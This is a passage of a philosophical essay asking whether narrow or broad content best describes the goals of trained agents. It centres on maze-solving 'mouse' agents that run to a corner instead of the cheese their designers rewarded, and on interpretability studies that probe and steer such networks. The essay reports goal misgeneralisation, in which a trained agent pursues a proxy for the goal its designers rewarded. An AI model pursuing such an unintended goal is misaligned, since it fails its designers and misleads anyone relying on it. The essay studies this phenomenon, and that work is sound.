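Since Butlin describes agents' actions only as contributing to greater reward, his account doesn't directly settle whether the mouse's goal is the cheese or the corner. Shea's theory may give a more definite answer. As Butlin explains it, if natural selection or learning preserves a feature because of its effects, the feature's function is to produce those effects. The first designer's mouse kept running to the top left because this took it to the cheese, which earned the point. If we extend the theory to goals, the mouse's goal is the cheese. Anyone who predicted its behaviour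 from that goal would wrongly expect it to follow the cheese to a new place.

Even this verdict can be disputed. Landau and Keren stress that, on Shea's theory, content also depends on how the rest of the system uses a representation, and the rest of this mouse's system uses it to steer towards the corner.

Twin training runs make the reply stronger. Suppose their training histories give one program the goal of reaching the cheese and the other the goal of reaching the corner. The networks are identical, so in the same maze they will behave the same way, apart from any random choices. If the cheese is far from the corner, at most one goal can correctly predict where both programs go.

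The defender can avoid this result by saying that a program's behaviour determines its goal. The two programs then have the same goal, whatever their designers rewarded. But this is hard to reconcile with Putnam's verdict that Oscar's history makes his word "water" apply only to H2O, even though he would also call XYZ "water".

The reply assumes that the mouse's history picks out the cheese, but *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) gives a reason to doubt this. Reinforcement learning responds only to how closely things are correlated with reward, and several things may be correlated with it at once. In the maze, the cheese was in the corner every time the mouse earned a point. If content depends on these correlations, the mouse's history doesn't settle whether it is after the cheese or the corner. The historical goal then yields no prediction, and so no wrong prediction, about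 where the mouse will go when the cheese moves. A historical theorist could appeal to the designer's code, which mentions only the cheese, but the code affected the mouse only through the points.

Buckner prefers a theory on which a representation is about whatever it would come to track better if the animal revised it by learning from its errors. For example, an animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck may expect quacking, hear none and change how it recognises ducks. Its earlier representation was about ducks because such changes tend to make it track ducks better.

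If the maze programs kept learning after the cheese moved, the first designer's rule would push her program towards the cheese, and the second designer's rule would keep hers going to the corner. The twins might then differ in content. But Buckner is concerned with errors that an animal can detect for itself, and he excludes learning in which someone outside supplies the right answer, so points from a designer's code may not count.

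Buckner also notes that scientists don't automatically give up a claim about content when it fails to predict behaviour. A person's concept of an apple is still about apples even if she occasionally applies it to wax fruit. A defender of the historical goal could likewise say that the mouse wants the cheese and has made a mistake, which would be reasonable if the mouse missed the cheese only now and then. But if it runs past the cheese in most new mazes, the claim that it wants the cheese lets us judge its behaviour but barely helps us predict where it will go.

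Perhaps neither "cheese" nor "corner" is right. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems may use categories that match none of ours. They imagine a program that searches medical, weather and traffic records for the reason people in a community are dying younger, and identifies a factor that no human language can describe. People might still cope by finding a concept of their own that corresponds to it well enough, or by introducing a new word for whatever the program picks out.

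The mouse that found the cheese in some of 122 places but not in others may be a modest example. If so, "seeks the corner" is a rough translation. Cappelen and Dever also suggest that familiar AI systems may have nothing like desires, though Butlin would say that a program trained by reinforcement learning has goals.

The defender's answer is good enough for an engineer with a single mouse, and she should call the mouse a corner-seeker. A mistaken cue therefore counts against theories that derive the goal from training, and only where those theories give a definite answer, but not against broad content in general.

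### Whether the mouse could have told the difference

The mouse's case seems to differ from Oscar's in an important way. Oscar can't tell H2O from XYZ, but the mouse's inputs distinguish the cheese from the corner, since the cheese appears on a grid of its own.

Brook and Stainton sort Fodor's problem cases by whether the subject has access to the difference in content. In a Twin Earth case nobody has access to it, and with elms and beeches only experts do. With Quine's rabbits and rabbit parts, the speaker has access to it even though the two always occur together. The cheese and the corner seem to belong in this last group.

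For a twin case, it is enough that the subject hasn't observed the difference, as Putnam's cooks with their aluminium and molybdenum pans show. A mouse that has found cheese only in the corner meets this condition, because it has never observed one without the other.

This reply works only if the cheese was always in the corner during training. Mice trained with the cheese elsewhere in 1 per cent of mazes had observed the difference thousands of times and still ran to the corner, so Putnam's condition no longer supports the reply.

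The reply also fails when someone moves the cheese. Oscar would drink XYZ as readily as H2O, so nothing inside him favours either liquid. But the mouse's weights determine whether it goes to the cheese or the corner. A close enough study of its network could therefore show where it will go, whereas looking inside Oscar would never show which liquid his thoughts are about.

None of this affects twin training runs, because those programs would have to tell apart the two reward rules. Both rules gave the same points at the same moments, so nothing in any training maze could have revealed which one applied, and in deployment there may be no points at all. The rule is hidden from the program much as the structure of water was hidden from Oscar in 1750.

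### Fodor's test for exceptions

Fodor could set exceptions aside if they were infrequent and, above all, unsystematic. Strict twins, near-twins and mistaken cues do differently on this test.

Actual strict twins are probably very rare, since few engineers would pay for a second training run if they knew it would produce the same network.

But nearby worlds count too, and every run that never separates two sensible goals has a twin in one of those worlds. These twins are systematic because they result from how the designers laid out the mazes, and anyone who knew the layout could predict which runs would have them. So if history gives the twins different goals, strict twins pass Fodor's test if we count only actual cases but fail it if we include nearby ones.

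They would also be more damaging than the jade villages, because at least one of the twin programs must fail to do what its historical goal predicts once the cheese moves, whereas villagers who stay at home still do what a broad law predicts.

Near-twins are networks trained under different reward rules that have slightly different weights but behave alike in nearly every maze. Because they aren't duplicates, they don't prove that one computational state can have two contents. But no two people are exact duplicates either, so real human cases such as jade also involve near-twins.

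Fodor needed content and computation to go together reliably, and with near-twins they may not, because the reward rule can't be inferred from differences due to rounding. Near-twins can probably occur even when the two rules sometimes disagree. If mice rewarded for reaching the cheese still ran to the corner after thousands of exceptions, mice rewarded for reaching the corner would presumably have run there too.

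Nobody knows how common near-twins are, because finding out would require retraining each program under a different rule. But they have a systematic cause wherever two goals that different designers might want rarely call for different behavior during training.

Mistaken cues are the most clearly systematic case, since Langosco and colleagues' agents failed in the same way across random seeds. Nobody knows how common such cues are across all networks, but Fodor's test depends more on whether they are systematic than on how common they are.

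These failures refute the generalisation that a trained network pursues whatever its designers rewarded. A broad law about agents that seek corners still holds, because the mouse's behaviour fits it. Fodor could therefore accept all these failures and still do without narrow content, as long as behaviour in new situations determines a network's goal. He would then have to explain why history determines what Oscar is thinking about but not what the mouse is seeking.

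## Whether a narrow description predicts an agent's behaviour better

It is easy to say that a mouse's goal was the corner after it has run past the cheese to get there, but it would be more useful to know this before moving the cheese. Suppose engineers have trained a program to steer a mouse through mazes with the cheese always in the top left corner, and nobody has yet seen how it behaves in any other maze. The engineers are about to put the cheese in the bottom right corner and want to predict where the mouse will go.

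### Four descriptions of one mouse

The engineers could take the mouse's goal from its reward history, for which they only need to read the reward rule. They would then predict that the mouse will follow the cheese to the bottom right. This prediction would often have been wrong about the mice that Langosco and colleagues trained.

They could instead say that the mouse's goal is whatever it would go to if the cheese and the corner were in different places, but the usual way to find this out is to separate them and watch. Before the first test, this approach predicts nothing, and straight afterwards "it seeks the corner" only redescribes the result. The description can then be used to predict where the mouse will go in the next maze. Similarly, someone who has just watched sugar dissolve in a cup of tea learns nothing more about that cup by calling sugar soluble, but can now predict what will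 happen in the next one. Brown and Young's ratings were useful in this way, correctly predicting most of the choices that the researchers had held back.

Fodor's earlier notion of narrow content, a function from environments to broad contents, would give the network a table of goals, with the cheese as its goal if the designers had rewarded the cheese and the corner if they had rewarded the corner. To fill in the table, the engineers need a theory of broad content. If their theory relies on reward history, the table gives this mouse the goal of reaching the cheese, and they make the same wrong prediction as before. If their theory relies on dispositions, every row has the same goal, but they can't fill it in until they have tested the mouse. The function therefore adds no prediction of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fodor's account also gives no procedure for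 finding the function, and suggests that what matters may be the algorithm in the subject that computes it.

Finally, the engineers could look for the internal features that drive the mouse's moves. If they found that its moves depended on its distance from the top left and hardly at all on the network's signal for the cheese, they could predict, before moving the cheese, that the mouse would run to the corner. This description is narrow, so it gives the same prediction for both programs in a pair of twin training runs.

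The table assumes that the mouse will in fact run to the corner.

| Description | What the engineers must know | Prediction for the first new maze | Prediction for later mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal from reward history | The reward rule | The cheese | The cheese, unless they change the theory |
| Goal from dispositions | What the mouse does when the two are apart | None | The corner |
| Function from environments to goals | A theory of broad content, applied to each training environment | Whatever that theory predicts | Whatever that theory predicts |
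| Internal features | The weights, and which activity drives the moves | The corner, if the analysis is right | The corner, if the analysis is right |

Anyone who has the weights can also run the network in a simulated maze with the cheese in a different place. That would show what the mouse will do, but it would be running the test early rather than predicting its result. An internal description predicts the result only if the evidence for it comes from another source, such as the network's activity in ordinary training mazes.

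A defender of reward history could avoid the wrong prediction by proposing that the mouse not only wants the cheese but also believes it is always in the top left. The mouse would then run to that corner, just as someone who wants milk walks to the fridge, not knowing that a flatmate has left the carton on the table. Daniel Dennett's proposal for narrow content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, suggests a similar answer. Dennett looks for the kind of world to which a subject is ideally suited, and this mouse is ideally suited to mazes with cheese in the top left corner.

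But the training record doesn't show whether the mouse has this belief or looks to see where the cheese is. The engineers would have to infer the belief from the test result, or find evidence of it inside the network.

### Three ways to handle the environment

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers look for such evidence. He wants them to identify an AI system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Ideally, they would build a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a win, and then the goal of making that move. It has to record the attitude as well as the content, because a system that believes there has been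 an earthquake is very different from one that wants one.

If content depends on the environment, internal activity isn't enough to produce such a log. Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with this:

- Researchers can use facts about the environment as well as facts about the system. But it may not be obvious in advance which facts they need, and some may be unknown.
- They can restrict interpretation to narrow content. Chalmers thinks that all mental states have narrow as well as broad content, and that the narrow kind may be enough for many purposes.
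- They can use environmental facts where these are available and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

The mixed approach seems the most practical for the maze program. If researchers used every environmental fact they had, they might include the reward rule and make the wrong prediction again. The description "it seeks the top left corner" leaves out the reward rule, but it isn't strictly narrow, because a mirrored copy of the network would seek the top right.

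The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that narrowness may be a matter of degree. One content is narrower than another if a duplicate would lack it only in a more remote possibility. By this measure, a goal of reaching the corner is narrower than a goal that depends on what the designers rewarded, because a designer can change the reward by typing one line of code, while mirroring the network's whole world would take a bigger change. This helps explain why a broad goal based on dispositions can predict behaviour about as well as a narrow one.

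Chalmers also describes two principles that many theories use to decide what an internal state represents. The first is based on the information the state carries, or what it correlates with. The second is based on how the system uses the state, or what behaviour it leads to. Researchers can test for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity. They can test for use by altering the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

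### Looking inside agents

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did both kinds of work on one of Langosco and colleagues' mice. This mouse had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes that had the cheese outside that area and at some point made the mouse choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top-right corner.

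The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so predictions based on the goal from its reward history were right more often than not. The researchers' statistical model, which used three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, did better. It correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of held-out mazes. The straight-line distance between the cheese and the point where the paths divided mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, which suggests that the sight of nearby cheese attracted the mouse. They made these predictions using only the mazes and the mouse's past behaviour.

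The researchers then looked at the network's activity about halfway through, where it forms 128 channels, each a grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the activity tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place there, the mouse's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40 per cent of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent.

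The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the place that matched the altered value, but they couldn't send it wherever they liked. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably encoded the cheese's location in other ways too.

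These results make it less likely that this mouse ran to the corner because it believed the cheese was there. Its network carried information about where the cheese was, and this information affected its moves, but in some mazes the mouse went to the corner anyway.

However, finding the 11 channels would not have let anyone predict how often the mouse would ignore the cheese. The researchers found them by comparing mazes with the cheese in different places, so they weren't predicting the mouse's behaviour from training mazes alone. Some of their later results surprised them. For example, adding a pattern of activity associated with the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting the pattern didn't make it less likely. If they had fully understood how the network chose its moves, they should have been able to predict this.

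Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to predicting behaviour. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and whether it would push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had made the moves.

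Bush and colleagues then altered this activity and got the agent to form and carry out different plans. This is good evidence that the agent used the plans they had found. But they tested the probes on levels of the same general kind as the training levels, so the results don't show whether the probes would still work after a change like moving the cheese. Knowing an agent's plan is also less informative than knowing its goal. We may be able to predict from the plan where the agent will push each box in one level, but not what it would do if pushing boxes onto targets no longer earned a reward.

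Other probes have been less accurate. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports results from a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network was trained on records of agents pursuing a series of subgoals, without labels for the subgoals. Probes identified the subgoal about 30 per cent of the time from early layers and about 50 per cent from deeper ones.

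Arghal and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids towards a goal square. In some grids they included a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When one of two equally good routes contained a useless key, the model collected it 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids with no key.

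Probes of the model's activity recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. Its activity carried more information about the layout and about plans several steps long before it reasoned about its next move, and more about the immediate move afterwards. Probing results may therefore depend on whether researchers probe before or after the model reasons.

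If two goals always coincide in an agent's training, its internal activity there might predict which one it will pursue when they separate. None of these studies checked this, which would be the clearest test of whether an internal description can predict behaviour better than watching the agent can.

### Computation without narrow content

An internal description might pass this test and still not describe content. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, argues that psychologists should classify a mind's computations narrowly but can describe their content broadly.

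Egan adapts an example from Martin Davies in which part of one creature's visual system works out depth by comparing the images from its two eyes. Another creature has a physically identical part in its auditory system, where it works out some property of sounds. Swapping the two parts would not change how either creature behaves. Egan concludes that they are the same mechanism, because they compute the same mathematical function. They represent different things only because their surroundings differ. Egan thinks something like this probably happens in real brains, since several senses may use the same device to smooth their signals.

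The main argument for classifying mechanisms narrowly is that a theory's laws cover more cases when its classifications depend less on surroundings. Narrow classification also forces researchers to describe the environment's contribution separately, so they can work out what would happen if the environment changed. Similarly, physicists who describe a ball separately from the slope it rolls down can predict how it would roll down a steeper one.

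Egan's approach describes the maze program's network separately from the maze. The network computes a policy, which stays the same whatever the designers rewarded and wherever they put the cheese. The policy and a particular maze together determine how likely the mouse is to take any given path. The description "It seeks the cheese" combined a fact about the network with a fact about the training mazes, so it could fail when the mazes changed.

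Egan still uses broad content to explain how, in the environment where the eyes normally work, computing a certain function amounts to seeing. Similarly, an explanation of why the mouse did so well in training has to mention the cheese. This resembles Aydede's suggestion that psychologists use one kind of content to predict behaviour and another to explain success, except that for Egan, what predicts behaviour needn't be content.

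This gives Fodor another way to do without narrow content. Oscar and Twin Oscar can fall under the same computational laws even though their thoughts are about different liquids. Fodor had said that the generalisation covering both twins was spurious, but Egan thinks it is worth having. If explorers found creatures on a distant planet who seemed to behave exactly as we do, scientists would naturally look for internal states that we share with them.

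Egan does allow some narrow content. David Marr, whose theory of vision is the paper's main example, described most visual states as representing things in the world, such as the direction a surface faces. But some states matched nothing simple in the world, and he described these as representing features of the image itself. This content is narrow because it doesn't depend on what lies beyond the image.

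A narrow description of the maze program is "it heads for the top left of its input grid". This is true of every copy, including one with mirrored inputs, and is much easier to state than Fodor's function. But it predicts the program's behaviour better than "it seeks the top left corner of the maze" only if someone changes how the maze appears in the inputs. Otherwise, the two descriptions give the same prediction.

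### Too coarse or too fine

Stephen Stich agreed that psychology should classify states by what is inside the subject, but thought narrow content was the wrong way to do it. In his 1991 essay *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, reprinted as Stich (2011), he called narrow content "too coarse and too ill behaved" for a serious science.

Stich's main example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Keller and Stich would each believe that there was a fat cat in the room if someone told them so. On Stich's definition, people who share a broad content also share a narrow one, and so do their duplicates, so his belief and Keller's have the same narrow content. But Stich could also acquire this belief by seeing the cat, and Keller could not. A law about people with this narrow content would leave out that difference.

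Stich preferred to classify states by what he called fat syntax. Two states have the same fat syntax if they have basically the same causal links to stimuli, behaviour and other internal states. Keller's belief and Stich's differ in fat syntax because different stimuli can produce them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Fodor's definition of narrow content on the grounds that people who share a broad content should sometimes differ in narrow content, as Pierre's two ways of thinking about London do. Kenneth Taylor suggested that Fodor's function could distinguish Keller's belief from Stich's, because they might have different broad contents in some environments. Stich replied that the function might then distinguish almost everyone, so that only exact duplicates would share a narrow content.

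A description of a trained network's behaviour can be too coarse or too detailed. "It seeks the corner" may be true of a mouse that always runs to the corner and roughly true of one that turns aside for nearby cheese, so it is too coarse to predict where the two mice will differ. But a complete list of what a network would do in every maze would probably differ between any two networks trained from different random seeds.

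Fat syntax doesn't avoid this difficulty, since someone still has to decide when two sets of causal links are "basically" the same. Any useful description ignores some differences. "Corner-seeker" may be detailed enough for an engineer who only needs to know whether a mouse is likely to miss the cheese, but if she needs to know which mazes are safe, she should also ask how close the cheese has to be to attract the mouse.

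Stich used "ill behaved" to mean that people's judgments about what someone believes can change with the context in which they are asked. Narrow content has the same problem if we define it in terms of ordinary beliefs. But the objection is weaker when researchers measure a goal from an agent's choices. Brown and Young's ratings, for example, don't depend on whether anyone would naturally say that the agent "wants" a red object.

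Stich's alternative also needs adapting before it could be used here. It treats the mind as a computer whose states are structured like sentences, and he acknowledged that this doesn't fit comfortably with neural networks.

### False or pointless

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue more generally, in their book *Narrow Content* (2018), that every version of the claim that thoughts have narrow content is either false or pointless. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021) set out this argument and reply to it in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*

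We can easily assign contents that duplicates must share, for example by saying that every thought has the content that two plus two is four. Such content would be narrow but useless, so a defender of narrow content has to add another condition. An obvious one is that the content must make each thought true or false in the right circumstances.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne test this condition with Mirror Man, whose body is perfectly symmetrical. He has two thoughts at the same time, one about the philosopher Kit Fine and the other about a wax statue of Fine. The thoughts are exactly alike in their general internal features, but one can be true while the other is false. If those features determine content, the two thoughts have the same content, so content alone can't determine which one is true.

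Mirror Man has both thoughts at the same time and place, so a defender could not separate them by saying that a thought's truth also depends on who has it, when and where. The defender could separate them by adding that truth depends on which thought it is, but then almost any assignment of contents would meet the condition.

Bourget and Mendelovici reply that the argument leaves out the most important condition, that a thought must represent the content we assign to it. Most of Mirror Man's thoughts don't represent that two plus two is four, so the useless assignment fails this condition. They also think that his two thoughts can differ in narrow content. Each may be about the person causing this experience, and he has two experiences, even if they are exactly alike. Both experiences are inside him, so the difference doesn't depend on his environment.

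The reply shows that whether narrow content exists is a substantial question, but not that narrow content would help anyone predict behaviour. Bourget and Mendelovici say that a defender of narrow content need not also hold that it explains action. So thoughts could have narrow contents that are of no use to a psychologist.

The worry about pointless contents applies to goals too. We could say that the maze program's goal is to do whatever its weights make it do. Every copy would share this goal, and it would fit every move, but it would add nothing to a description of the weights, and the mouse could never fail to achieve it. We can rule out such goals by requiring that something in the network carries information about the goal and guides the mouse towards it, as Chalmers's two principles suggest. The cheese-tracking channels partly meet this requirement for the cheese, even though the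 mouse doesn't always go to it.

### Whether the weights are enough

A complete computational description of the maze program consists of its weights and the rules for using them. An engineer can use these to calculate how the mouse is likely to behave in any maze before building it. No theory of content can predict the mouse's behaviour more accurately.

Chalmers accepts that such explanations often predict better, but he thinks they may be too complicated for people to understand, don't show why a system acted as it did, and may miss generalisations. The network that Mini and colleagues studied had 3.5 million weights, and nobody could see from a list of them that the mouse sought corners. Two mice trained from different seeds may both run to the top left despite having quite different weights, and "they seek the corner" describes what they have in common.

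A shorter computational description could also do this. An engineer might say that both networks choose moves that shorten the path to the top left of the input grid. She could then predict that the mice will find a way around a new wall, which she couldn't predict from knowing only that they usually move up and left. She could make the same prediction from the description "they seek the corner".

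It is debatable whether the shorter description already describes content. Egan grants that describing a mechanism by its mathematical function is semantic in one sense, because its states then stand for mathematical objects. But they needn't stand for anything in the maze. One reason to say that a mouse has a goal is that it can then fail to reach it, for example if walls completely surround the corner. The computational description can include the fact that the mouse never gets there, but not that this is a failure.

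This difference doesn't change where either description predicts the mouse will go. Chalmers thinks that disputes about which states are really beliefs are at least partly verbal, and the same may be true of whether to call the mouse's tendency a goal. The difference does matter to a designer who wants to know whether the mouse has done its job, but she has to judge that by the goal she intended, which she can't discover from the weights.
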